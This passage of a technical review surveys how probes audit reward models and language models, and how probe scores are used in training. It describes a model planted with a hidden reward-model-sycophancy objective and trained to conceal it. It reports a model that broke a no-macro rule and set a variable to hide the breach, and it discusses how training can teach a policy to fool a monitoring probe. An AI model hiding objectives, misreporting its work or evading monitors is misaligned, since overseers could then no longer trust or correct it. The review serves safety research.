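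Probes on GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the strongest reward models, averaged 79.6% accuracy on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. A baseline on the same Llama model averaged 75.2% and 62.0%, so most of the probes' accuracy did not depend on the reward model's training. On the easy version, the reward model beat the baseline by 10.5 points on harmlessness but by only 2 to 5 points on each of the other properties. No reward model ranked high on all six properties.

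Some of the scores may be less informative than they seem. Probes on five reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on the easy complexity task, as would happen if each probe always predicted the more common label.

Huo and colleagues also tested whether the probes predict how useful a reward model is in training. They trained ten reward models, using two Llama models and five amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 examples. They used each one to train the same policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For every property, the probe's accuracy on the hard version correlated with the policy's win rate, with a coefficient above 0.8.

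That is good evidence that the benchmark can rank reward models from the same training recipe, but weaker evidence that it can rank those from different developers. The ten models differed mainly in how much data they were trained on, and more data could improve both the probe's accuracy and the policy without one explaining the other.

Huo and colleagues also used distances between activations to decide when to distrust a reward. They grouped labelled answers into clusters and measured how far each new answer lay from the nearest cluster centre. When PPO skipped the most distant answers, the policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when it skipped the same number at random. Closeness to the harmlessness clusters shows only that an answer resembles the labelled examples. The reward could still depend on something other than harmlessness, although Huo and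 colleagues interpret closeness as a sign that it relies on harmlessness.

### Tracing where the reward comes from

An auditor has to change the activations to find out what the reward depends on. *reward-lens*, a software library by Nadaf (2026), makes this easier for reward models. Most tools for studying language models assume that the output is a choice of token, but a reward model outputs a single score, w·h + b. The library uses the weight vector w as a ready-made probe direction. It can apply w at every layer to see where the preference between two answers emerges, and split the final score exactly into contributions from the model's components. It can also swap a component's activations between the two answers and measure how much the reward changes.

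Nadaf found that a component's contribution often doesn't match the effect of swapping it. In one pair of answers scored by Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the largest contribution came from a component in the last layer, but swapping it had almost no effect. The largest effects came from the first two layers. Across three such pairs, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for a second reward model.

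These correlations are rough because they rest on only one pair for each of three qualities. Swapping activations in the first layer also replaces much of the information about which words the answer contains, so a large effect there doesn't mean that the layer computes the preference. An auditor still shouldn't blame a component for a bias just because it contributes a lot to the score. The library's built-in bias tests use only one to three pairs each, and Nadaf recommends that users supply their own.

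### Comparing a policy's activations with its feedback

A policy has no reward output to inspect, so the auditor has to estimate what it learned. Luke Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made an early attempt in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), later presented at NeurIPS 2024. They use "learned feedback patterns" to mean the changes in activations that feedback training causes and that help the model earn reward. They wanted to estimate the feedback implied by those activations and compare it with the feedback the model had received.

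In their most detailed test, they trained three small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4, so the true feedback for each word was known.

They then wrote sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They took the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as the implied reward for "great", and the negative of the distance between "awful" and "okay" as the implied penalty for "awful". They trained a linear probe to predict these values from activations passed through a sparse autoencoder. After rescaling, they compared the probe's predictions with the VADER ratings.

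Some of the probes' predictions were far from VADER's ratings. VADER rates "precious" at +2.7, for example, but the probe on GPT-Neo-125m predicted −0.81. Across the whole list, the probes' rankings hardly agreed with VADER's. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.093 for the best model, Pythia-160m, which means that about 55% of pairs were in the right order. For the other two models, τ was indistinguishable from zero. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, predicting the right sign for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones.

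A gap of this kind may arise because the model has not learned the rating or because the probe cannot read it. Luke Marks and colleagues favour the first explanation because the errors were smaller for words that the trained model generated more often, but they acknowledge that a linear probe on five layers may be unable to recover such fine-grained rewards.

In two further tasks, the probes classified the implied feedback only as positive or negative, with at least 99.8% accuracy. But the positive and negative texts were rewrites that differed in how toxic, dangerous or biased they were, and a model can probably detect those differences without any feedback training. To attribute this accuracy to the feedback training, an auditor would also need to run the same probe on the model from before that training.

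The researchers had GPT-4 pick out features that seemed related to the film-review task and then removed them. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m, but did not change for GPT-Neo-125m. So these features accounted for only a small part of what the models had learned.

### Different algorithms leave different traces

The training algorithm also affects what a probe detects afterwards. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six algorithms, all on versions of one preference dataset. At every layer, they fitted a linear probe to the difference between the activations for the chosen and rejected answers.

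| Algorithm | How it learns | Effect on the probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | From single answers marked good or bad | Highest of the six |
| GRPO | From rewards compared within a group of answers | Higher than before training |
| PPO | From rewards | Little change |
| SimPO | From pairs, without a reference model | Little change |
| DPO | From pairs, with a reference model | Lower on Llama and Qwen |
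| ORPO | From pairs, as part of ordinary fine-tuning | Lower on Llama and Qwen |

The models' answers don support the idea that lower probe accuracy means a model learned the preferences less well. DPO and KTO had opposite effects on probe accuracy but barely changed answer quality. On a test of quality, Llama scored 6.33 out of 10 before training, 6.45 after DPO and 6.31 after KTO, while Qwen scored 7.35, 7.39 and 7.28. ORPO may have lowered probe accuracy because it badly damaged both models, cutting Llama's quality score to 2.12.

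Further analysis suggested that DPO rotated features the model already had, while ORPO weakened them. Sinha and colleagues made no interventions, so they cannot say whether these changes affect behaviour. The starting models had also already had instruction training, so the comparison shows what each algorithm adds to a model that other feedback may have shaped.

### Auditing the data before training

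Finding a bad lesson in the data takes less work than finding it in a trained model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (June 2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues look for features that separate chosen answers from rejected ones and use them to predict what training will teach.

They run both answers in every pair through a model with a sparse autoencoder and group the features that tend to be active together. A feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over a group of features gives a score u for each pair. The method also sorts the pairs into topics, without using the information about which answer won. For each topic and group of features, it then computes

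Δ = (average u inside the topic) − (average u outside it)

Suppose features related to refusing a request average +0.05 in most of the dataset but −0.15 for pairs about dangerous requests. Δ is then −0.20, which suggests that training on these data makes the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The comparison with other topics matters because chosen answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind. Bhalla and colleagues apply a statistical test to each difference and keep only those with the same sign in both halves of the data.

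They tried this on Dolci, a public preference dataset from the developers of the Olmo models. The method flagged groups of pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request. As these pairs suggested, four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with harmful requests more often after DPO on Dolci. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so the data seem to have taught them to comply in general.

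A second version of the method starts from types of prompt instead of types of answer, and it found narrower problems. Some preference pairs rewarded flattering replies to speculative physics ideas, fan fiction on questionable subjects, links in answers about sensitive topics, and knowledge of which benchmark a question came from. All four behaviours became more common after DPO, and the links were almost always invented.

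Bhalla and colleagues also compared predicted and actual changes across all the groups of features. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the version that starts from answers and 58% in the one that starts from prompts. These figures are impressive, but the prompts came from Dolci itself, and the same kind of features supplied both the prediction and the measurement. The weaker result matters for auditing because many of the prompt groups each make up only about 0.1% of the data, and auditors often most want to find rare, specific lessons.

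Removing examples of a behaviour from one dataset may also not be enough to stop a model from learning it. After the researchers deleted the questionable fan fiction from the preference data, DPO still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They then found many more such examples in the data from an earlier stage of training.

### The planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues also planted five traits in the training data: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and a habit of bringing up goblins. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in the first stage of training and created new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in the second. This small share was enough to teach every trait, and goblins came up in half of the answers to one set of test prompts.

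They then tried to block the traits during training by steering, by adding a prompt that asked for the trait, by filtering out tokens and by subtracting a probe's score from the reward. All four methods reduced the traits substantially, although filtering tokens was less reliable for traits that spread over a whole answer.

The researchers in this experiment knew which traits they had planted and built each trait's direction from separate labelled examples, so the results show that developers can suppress a trait once they have identified it. The experiment did not test whether the audit can discover a trait. That would require planting a trait and seeing whether an auditor who hadn't been told about it could find it in the rankings.

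### A blind search for a hidden objective

Anthropic ran a blind test of that kind on a trained model in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku an objective they call reward-model sycophancy, which means doing whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it.

They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which is evidence that it had learned a general objective of exploiting reward model biases, not just the 47 it was rewarded for. Further training taught it to keep this objective secret.

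Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The times below show how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the biases.

| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse-autoencoder feature | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Conversation, features and prefilled replies, then a feature | 11 hours |
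| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled replies and searches of the data | 6 hours |
| 4 | Conversation only | None | Over 14 hours |

Team 1 succeeded because one researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. After going through almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was most active on the invented documents. Activations led the researcher to this feature, but the researcher could interpret it only by reading the training texts that activated it.

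Team 2 alternated between methods. It found odd habits in conversations with the model, and used a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject to find similar features. One of these led the team to 44 training examples, out of about 70,000, in which the developers had accidentally left the model's private notes. The team then began a reply with the label on those notes and had the model continue it, a technique called prefilling, and this revealed more habits. When the team put a list of the habits into a prompt, the eighth most active feature was one for reward-model biases.

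Team 3 never used the model's activations. It prefilled replies with the start of a secret note about what not to mention, and the model's continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when a search for the name of an invented person found one of the documents. That match was a quirk of the experiment, but the planned search would also have worked.

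Team 4 failed, identifying less than 15% of the behaviours in more than 70 researcher-hours. It could in principle have succeeded through conversation alone, because the model would describe the Oxford study and all the biases when asked directly about the study.

### What the activations added

Team 1 used sparse autoencoders to quickly expose what the model was hiding, but an auditor could have made the same discovery without looking inside the model. Samuel Marks and colleagues tried an ordinary search, using a small separate embedding model to find training texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence. One of the invented documents came 20th in the results, even though only one text in 10,000 in the collection was about the biases.

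The features did help where search failed. A search using an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate, usually didn't find the documents, because the recipe doesn't mention reward models. The relevant features were active on such examples. Two of them were also active on more than 90% of the tokens that open the assistant's turn, even in ordinary conversations. However, the researchers knew the answer when they ran these checks, so it is unclear whether an auditor who didn't know it would have thought to look there.

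The model was also easier to audit than a real one might be, because the documents stated the secret outright. There were only four teams, and they differed in size, so their times can't be used to rank the methods.

A later study used the same model to test whether an auditor could succeed without the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training objective was accurate reconstruction plus a KL penalty, so nobody had to label what the activations meant.

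They gave the tool to an AI agent acting as the auditor, which could find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and descriptions of the activations mentioned known biases of reward models. The tool's own training data also did not include the invented documents, but the tool started as a copy of the audited model and so already had some knowledge of them.

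Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general data did not help the agent. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. When the agent could search only the part of the training data that contained the documents, it did well without the new tool, and adding the tool did not improve its results.

### Testing a suspicion and finding one

None of the successful audits in either study relied on a labelled probe. This isn't surprising, because training a probe for reward-model sycophancy requires examples of it, and nobody would collect those without already suspecting the problem. Unsupervised tools, such as sparse autoencoders and the describing models of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, don't need labelled examples of the problem, so auditors can use them to work out what to suspect.

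An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations from well before the reply began repeatedly included the claim that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the developers to look for and find training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what question they could have asked a supervised tool to learn this.

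The same tool gave reason to suspect Claude Mythos Preview of reward hacking. The model had used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then set a variable to indicate that it hadn't. The tool's descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not.

Such descriptions are leads that need checking, because the tool often invents details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several tokens. When an auditor asks a model direct questions about an activation, the question also suggests an answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording the question changed the scores of such tools by up to ten percentage points.

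Searching without a hypothesis also produces false leads because so many features are tested. The sparse autoencoder in Samuel Marks and colleagues' follow-up had a million features, so a test that wrongly flags one irrelevant feature in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false leads.

A labelled probe becomes useful once an auditor suspects that a model is writing for a grader. The auditor can collect examples with and without the behaviour, train a probe on them and measure how common the signal is across thousands of conversations. They can also intervene on the model's activations. In a toy version of the grader problem, the system prompt revealed a reward for even numbers, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when the user had asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted the change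 into a direction and added it to the model's activations. Odd answers became much more common, and a random direction had a smaller effect. It makes sense to search the data and question the model before training any probe, because those methods took little effort in the auditing game and produced much of the progress.

### What a null result is worth

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found any problem that existed. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that never raises false alarms. If the method detects 90% of hidden objectives, finding nothing lowers that chance to 0.02/0.82, or about 2%. If it detects only 30%, the chance falls only to 0.14/0.94, or about 15%.

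Team 4 worked for more than 70 hours and failed to find an objective that was there, which shows that effort alone may not be enough. The choice of layer can also affect what an audit finds. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tool about two-thirds of the way through the model instead of just before the middle, its descriptions named individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

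A null result from a labelled probe covers even less. It applies only to one target, as the labels define it, at the layer and tokens that the probe reads. If a probe finds no flattery, the model may still have learned to delete tests. The probe may also miss flattery if training has changed the model's activations since the probe's labels were collected, as happened with the preference probe that Gilg and colleagues applied to a model fine-tuned to be a sadist.

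Auditors can measure how much a null result means by planting the problem in a copy of the model and checking whether the same procedure finds it. The person running the procedure shouldn't know what was planted, and auditors should repeat the trial with several problems, since one success reveals little about the detection rate. Even then, the measured rate may overstate how often the procedure finds real problems. Planted objectives tend to come from a concentrated set of examples or documents, whereas a model could pick up a real one from small hints spread throughout its training data.

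## Using a probe's score as a training signal

A developer who has a probe for some behaviour can use it to train that behaviour into a model or out of it. This is most useful when answers are hard to grade any other way. For example, checking 60 facts in a biography takes a person or a model with a search engine, whereas tests can check a program in seconds. But training also rewards outputs that the probe wrongly scores well, so it matters how much the policy can learn about the probe.

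### Five ways to use a score

The table lists five ways a score can enter training, from the least direct to the most direct.

| Use of the score | What reaches the policy | What the policy can learn about the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which texts to train on | A fixed set of texts | Broad biases, such as a tendency to score short answers higher |
| Labelling preference pairs | A fixed set of winners and losers | The same biases, more sharply, because each pair contrasts a high score with a low one |
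| Dropping flagged answers | Whether each new answer fell below a threshold | Which kinds of answer get through |
| Adding the score to the reward, or subtracting it | A graded score for each new answer | Which changes in the text raise or lower the score |
| Putting the score in the loss and passing the gradient through the probe | The direction in which to move each activation | In effect, the probe's weights |

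When a developer uses a probe only to choose data or label pairs, the scoring ends before training starts. The policy may still learn errors that recur throughout the dataset, but it gets no feedback from the probe on new answers. Developers lose some of this protection if they repeat the cycle with answers from each newly trained model.

Using a probe to drop answers or change their reward turns training into a search for answers that fool the probe, because the probe scores new answers at every step. An answer that fools it by chance receives more reward than it should, and the policy then writes more answers like it. A yes-or-no verdict gives the policy less information about the probe than a graded score does. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* uses such verdicts, with a threshold that 5% of harmless validation examples exceed. Once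 an answer scores below the threshold, the policy gains nothing by lowering the score further.

### Subtracting a score from the reward

The usual formula is

r′ = r − λs

where r is the ordinary reward, s is the probe's score for an unwanted behaviour and λ sets the size of the penalty. For a wanted behaviour, the developer adds λs instead. The penalty that Jiang and colleagues used against coding shortcuts had this form.

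Suppose a policy writes four answers to a coding problem, and a probe scores each for signs of reward hacking. The table shows the new rewards and the advantages that GRPO computes from them.

| Answer | r | s | r′ when λ = 0.5 | Advantage | r′ when λ = 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, looks like a hack | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.58 | −0.6 | −0.79 |
| Passes, looks honest | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | +1.34 | 0.8 | +1.66 |
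| Fails, looks honest | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.85 | −0.2 | −0.09 |
| Fails, looks slightly suspicious | 0 | 0.3 | −0.15 | −1.07 | −0.6 | −0.79 |

With the smaller penalty, training still encourages the likely hack. The larger penalty discourages the hack, but it also means that training does little to discourage the honest failure.

When every answer in a group passes, the size of the penalty weight λ doesn't matter. The rewards then differ only in the penalty λs, where s is the probe's score, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. The probe's score therefore determines the whole update for that group, even if the penalty is tiny. Such groups become more common as the policy gets better at the task.

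### Changing the text or changing the activations

A policy can get a lower score by writing different text or by processing the same text differently. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate these two effects mathematically. If s(y) is the score of an answer y, and the policy writes y with probability π(y), the gradient of the average score is

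E[s(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

where ∇ means the rate of change as the model's weights change. Moving against the first term makes high-scoring answers less likely. Moving against the second lowers the score of an answer whose words stay the same. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, because it treats the reward as a fixed number.

A loss that passes the gradient through the probe uses the second term. For a linear probe with score w·h + b, the derivative of the score with respect to the activation h is w, which gives the optimiser the direction in activation space that changes the score fastest.

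Even when the second term is blocked, each update can change the policy's activations. If the probe reads those activations, its score for a given text can change too. Developers can avoid this with a frozen scorer, an unchanging copy of the original model that reads the policy's text and supplies activations to a fixed probe. The same text then always gets the same score, so the policy can improve its score only by writing different text.

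The model may still write bad text, because the probe can misjudge it, but a reader can at least see the problem. In Fel and colleagues' tests on harmful content, rewards from a frozen scorer produced less harmful but equally useful answers compared with rewards from probes that the researchers kept updating during training.

The text doesn't show changes in the activations. When Fel and colleagues trained a model not to hack its reward, passing the gradient through the probe's score made the original probe much worse at detecting hacks, even though hacking became rarer.

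Gradients can also limit how much a model relies on a concept, without discouraging it from representing the concept. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications, which may represent an applicant's gender but shouldn't base its decision on it. Their penalty is the average of ν², where ν measures how strongly the model's output responds to changes along the concept's direction. With this penalty, models of 7 to 32 billion parameters learned less sycophancy from the same preference data. A judge that reads only the output can't supply such a signal, because it can't tell from a single case what the output depended on.

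### Two attempts to reduce toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried an indirect and a direct method on a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training. They prompted the model with toxic comments from online discussions, and a text classifier labelled its replies as toxic or not. They then trained linear probes, on 500 examples each, to predict these labels from the model's average activation.

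In the indirect version, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The replies with the lowest and highest toxicity scores from the probe became the winner and loser for standard DPO training. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe, to 15% with the average of ten, and to 11% when the text classifier's scores were used to choose the pairs instead. The classifier had an advantage because it was also used to label the probes' data and judge the final replies.

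In the direct version, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to predict the toxic comments themselves. The aim was to let a model learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. The loss was

L = L_text + λp(h)

where L_text measures how badly the model predicts the next word, and p(h) is the probe's estimate that the text is toxic. The gradient passed through the probe, whose own weights stayed fixed. Without the penalty, toxic replies rose from 22% to 38%. With it, they rose to 35%.

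The weak result makes sense because the comments are fixed, so the model can't lower the penalty by writing something less toxic. It can only change its activations, while the rest of the loss trains it to predict toxic words. A model could lower both the penalty and the rest of the loss by representing toxic text in a way that the probe scores as harmless, which wouldn't make its replies more polite.

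The experiment is too small to show how much this matters. Each percentage comes from 100 replies and one training run, so the penalty's apparent benefit amounts to three replies. Wehner and Fritz also varied λ from 1 to 1,000 and tried three ways of combining ten probes. Toxicity ranged from 32% to 42% and did not fall steadily as the penalty grew. One version trained on comparisons chosen to reduce toxicity and the other on toxic text, so their results don't isolate the effect of passing the gradient through the probe.

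### Rewarding a model for correcting its own errors

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, is the most detailed attempt to use probes as the main reward. The goal was to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in Gemma-3-12B. The model wrote long answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biography, law and medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted roughly 5 million claims from these answers and checked them with web searches. About 23% of the claims were unsupported.

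They used these labels to train two probes for finding errors. A localisation probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and a classification probe estimates the chance that the claim is false. The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out claims. When it scores a claim at 0.7 or higher, the policy has to maintain, retract or correct the claim.

Two more probes score the response. The retraction probe predicts whether the policy withdrew the right part of the claim, and the correction probe predicts whether it fixed the error without adding a new one. Each had an AUROC of 0.88. Corrections are much harder than retractions. Before training, 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections succeeded, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

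The policy could therefore earn easy rewards by retracting everything. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues set the rewards as follows, where p is the relevant probe's estimate of success:

correction: p

retraction: 0.65 × (p − λ)

Both p in the first formula and p − λ in the second stay between 0.1 and 0.95, so the policy gains nothing from pushing a probe's estimate to an extreme. Training raises λ when more than 40% of valid responses are retractions and lowers it when fewer are. If λ is 0.2, a retraction with p = 0.9 earns 0.46, less than a correction with p = 0.5. The original Gemma also checks each response, giving vague ones a reward of 0 and illegible ones −0.2.

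During training, all four probes read the activations of the original Gemma as it processed the policy's text. Prasad and colleagues used this frozen model so that the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. A KL penalty and the checks on the writing also made it harder to earn reward with strange text.

### What training added and what the monitor added

The headline 58% reduction in hallucinations applies only when the probes also run at test time. As the model writes, the probes find doubtful claims. The policy drafts 32 responses to each claim, and a reward probe helps pick one. The system inserts that response into the answer, and the model continues from there. The next table separates the contributions.

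| Set-up | Hallucinations left for every 100 from the original model |
|---|---|
| Original model alone | 100 |
| Trained model alone | 90 |
| Original model with the monitor | 69 |
| Trained model with the monitor, one response per claim | 43 |
| Trained model with the monitor, best of 32 responses | 42 |

If a developer trained Gemma this way but deployed it without the probes, hallucinations would fall by only 10%. The training helps much more when the monitor is running, cutting the remaining hallucinations from 69 to 43. This is because most of the training teaches the model how to respond when the monitor interrupts it.

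In the full system, 35 of the 58 points come from hallucinations that the model never writes. Once an answer contains a correction, later claims are less likely to build on the error, and the model may also become more careful. Another 13 points come from corrections and retractions. The evaluation counts these errors as resolved even though the false claim stays in the text, followed by something like "actually, let me check that".

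Without interruptions, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't achieve its 10% by saying less. Its scores changed by no more than a point on nine of ten standard benchmarks and fell by two points on the tenth, MMLU. However, the evidence depends heavily on Gemini, which labelled the probes' training data and judged the final answers, although Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand.

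The probes also picked up judgements that Gemma couldn't express when asked. The untrained model fixed or properly retracted 17% of detected hallucinations. Using the probes to choose among 256 responses raised this to 34%, while using Gemma's own marks out of ten raised it to only 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own marks made the policy hallucinate more.

*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web summary of the work, suggests three reasons why a model might fail to use information it has. The model may not reliably recognize that a task calls for facts, since people also ask it for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers. The model's mechanisms for checking a fact may also be poorly connected to those that produce the claim.

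### How much cheaper the probes were

Prasad and colleagues estimate that their probes cost about 90 times less per graded response than Gemini. Each of the first 300 training steps used 32,768 responses. At $35 per thousand web searches, grading all of those responses with Gemini would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone. Running the probes took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors and cost about $3,818.

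The comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini checked the 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and then graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. That comes to roughly 1.65 million requests, or about $58,000 at the same price per search. Including this cost, the total saving for a single training run would be closer to sixfold. The 90-fold figure applies to further runs that reuse the same probes.

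### The policy that stopped standing its ground

The monitor sometimes flags a correct claim. Before training, Gemma kept such claims 29% to 44% of the time when it drafted one response to each. After training, it kept almost none, so it unnecessarily corrected or retracted about one correct claim per answer, out of roughly 60 claims. The 58% figure is net of these new errors.

The reward can explain this behaviour without assuming that the policy learned to fool the probes. The rules gave no reward for standing by a claim. Prasad and colleagues had also trained the two reward probes only on responses to false claims, so their training data included no examples of a model wrongly withdrawing a true claim. The policy learned to treat an interruption as a sign that it had made a mistake, which was usually correct because about 85% of the monitor's flags were correct.

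The consequences can be worse than losing one fact. In an answer about a real US Supreme Court case, the policy wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it said. About 3% of answers derailed in this way. An obvious remedy to test would be adding correct claims to the reward probes' training data and rewarding the policy for defending them.

### When a more accurate probe is a worse reward

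A frozen scorer can be a different model from the policy. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a linear probe on Qwen3-1.7B to train a larger model, Qwen3-4B. The task was to answer science questions, each with its own rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The scorer reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and the probe estimates from the last token's activation whether the answer meets that criterion. The reward is the weighted total over all the criteria.

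GPT-4o labeled 500 answers for about $2.43. After GRPO training with the probe's reward, the policy's rubric score, also assigned by GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with a reward from Qwen3-8B, prompted to write verdicts, raised the score to only 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. The whole run took only 1.26 times as long, because the rest of training also takes time. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy's answer to the original model's on 72 of 100 questions.

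Xie and colleagues also trained policies with probes on Qwen3 models of other sizes.

| Model the probe reads | Agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers (F1) | Rubric score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Training against the most accurate probe produced the worst policy. A possible reason is that the larger probes scored nearly all of the policy's answers close to the maximum, leaving little difference between answers to the same question. GRPO learns only from those differences. If four answers score 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99, dividing by the standard deviation gives the second an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had scored 0 and the others 1. A developer should therefore check how a probe's scores vary across answers to the same question, as well as its accuracy on a fixed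 test set.

### Filtering out reasoning after the answer is settled

Reasoning models often keep writing after they could already give the right answer. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) calls this extra text "reasoning theatre". Its method, ProFIL, drops answers that contain too much of it.

To label the reasoning, they cut it off after each step and told the model to answer immediately. If the forced answer is first correct after step 4 of 10, steps 5 to 10 count as theatre. If the model starts with a wrong answer and later corrects it, the steps up to the correction don't count. They trained a probe to recognise theatre from the original model's activations, then froze both that model and the probe. During training, the filter flags an answer if the probe's average score over the reasoning steps reaches a threshold.

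The filter sets a flagged answer's reward to 0 before GRPO computes the group's average and standard deviation, and afterwards sets that answer's advantage to 0. Suppose four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the filter flags the second. The rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 1, with an average and standard deviation of 0.5. The advantages are then 1, 0, −1 and 1, compared with 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 and 0.58 without the filter.

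Training therefore ignores the padded answer instead of penalizing it, and encourages the two unpadded correct answers more strongly. But it also ignores wrong answers that the probe flags, even though plain GRPO would discourage them.

The clearest results come from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Parekh and Goyal also tested a length penalty, which subtracts 0.25 from the reward for every 10,000 characters.

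| Training | Answers flagged for theatre | Problems solved | Average reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.7% | 21.4% | 12,382 characters |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 37.4% | 22.9% | 11,349 characters |
| GRPO with the probe filter | 7.6% | 18.3% | 11,875 characters |

The length penalty gave the shortest reasoning but the most theatre, so the filter did more than shorten the text. The same probe that shaped the training also measured the flagged share, so an independent check is essential. GPT-4.1, given only a written description of faithful reasoning, rated 49% of answers faithful after plain GRPO and 73% after training with the filter. Another judge compared answers in pairs and found a smaller difference, rating the plain GRPO answer more padded in 57% of pairs, against 50% expected by chance.

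The size of the effect also depends on the cut-off for flagging an answer in the evaluation. The table uses a strict cut-off of 0.9. At 0.2, the cut-off the filter used in training, the share of answers flagged fell from 42% to 27%.

The accuracy figures come from the final models, which always generated the most likely next token. Parekh and Goyal also report an improvement from 0.30 to 0.37, but that compares the best points during training and uses randomly sampled answers. They acknowledge that the conclusion about accuracy depends on the measure. On the final test, the filtered model solved 24 of 131 problems and the plain one solved 28, a difference too small to establish that filtering lowered accuracy.

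There is still a reason to expect one. An answer that never becomes correct has no point at which it is settled, so by definition it contains no theatre. Answers with high theatre scores therefore tend to be the successful ones. After plain GRPO, the third of answers with the highest scores were correct about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% for the lowest third. On a task where successes are rare, the filter discards many of them. A policy could even reduce its measured theatre by solving fewer problems, but that can't explain most of this result, because flagged answers fell from 35 to 10 while solved problems fell by only four.

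Results on the other three tasks were less informative. The reported 100% reduction in theatre on grade-school mathematics was a fall from three flagged answers in 500 to none. On multiple-choice questions, flagged answers fell from eight in 500 to four, and on a tool-use task the flagged share of each answer's planning fell from 52.7% to 46.8%. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 77.8% to 83.0%, but Parekh and Goyal trained each version only once, so some of that gain may be variation between training runs.

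## Keeping a probe accurate while training on it

Before training on a probe, a developer usually tests it on saved answers with known labels. A probe that does well on this test may still become less accurate during training, because the policy can learn to lower the probe's score while keeping the behaviour the probe should detect.

A probe can become much less accurate during training even if its score for any given response never changes. Suppose it catches 90% of the reward hacks in a test set, and the 10% it misses are all of one kind. Suppose training on its score then makes the hacks it catches ten times rarer and the others ten times more common. For every 100 hacks before training, there are now 9 that the probe catches and 100 that it misses, so its detection rate has dropped from 90% to about 8%.

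### Three environments with a way to cheat

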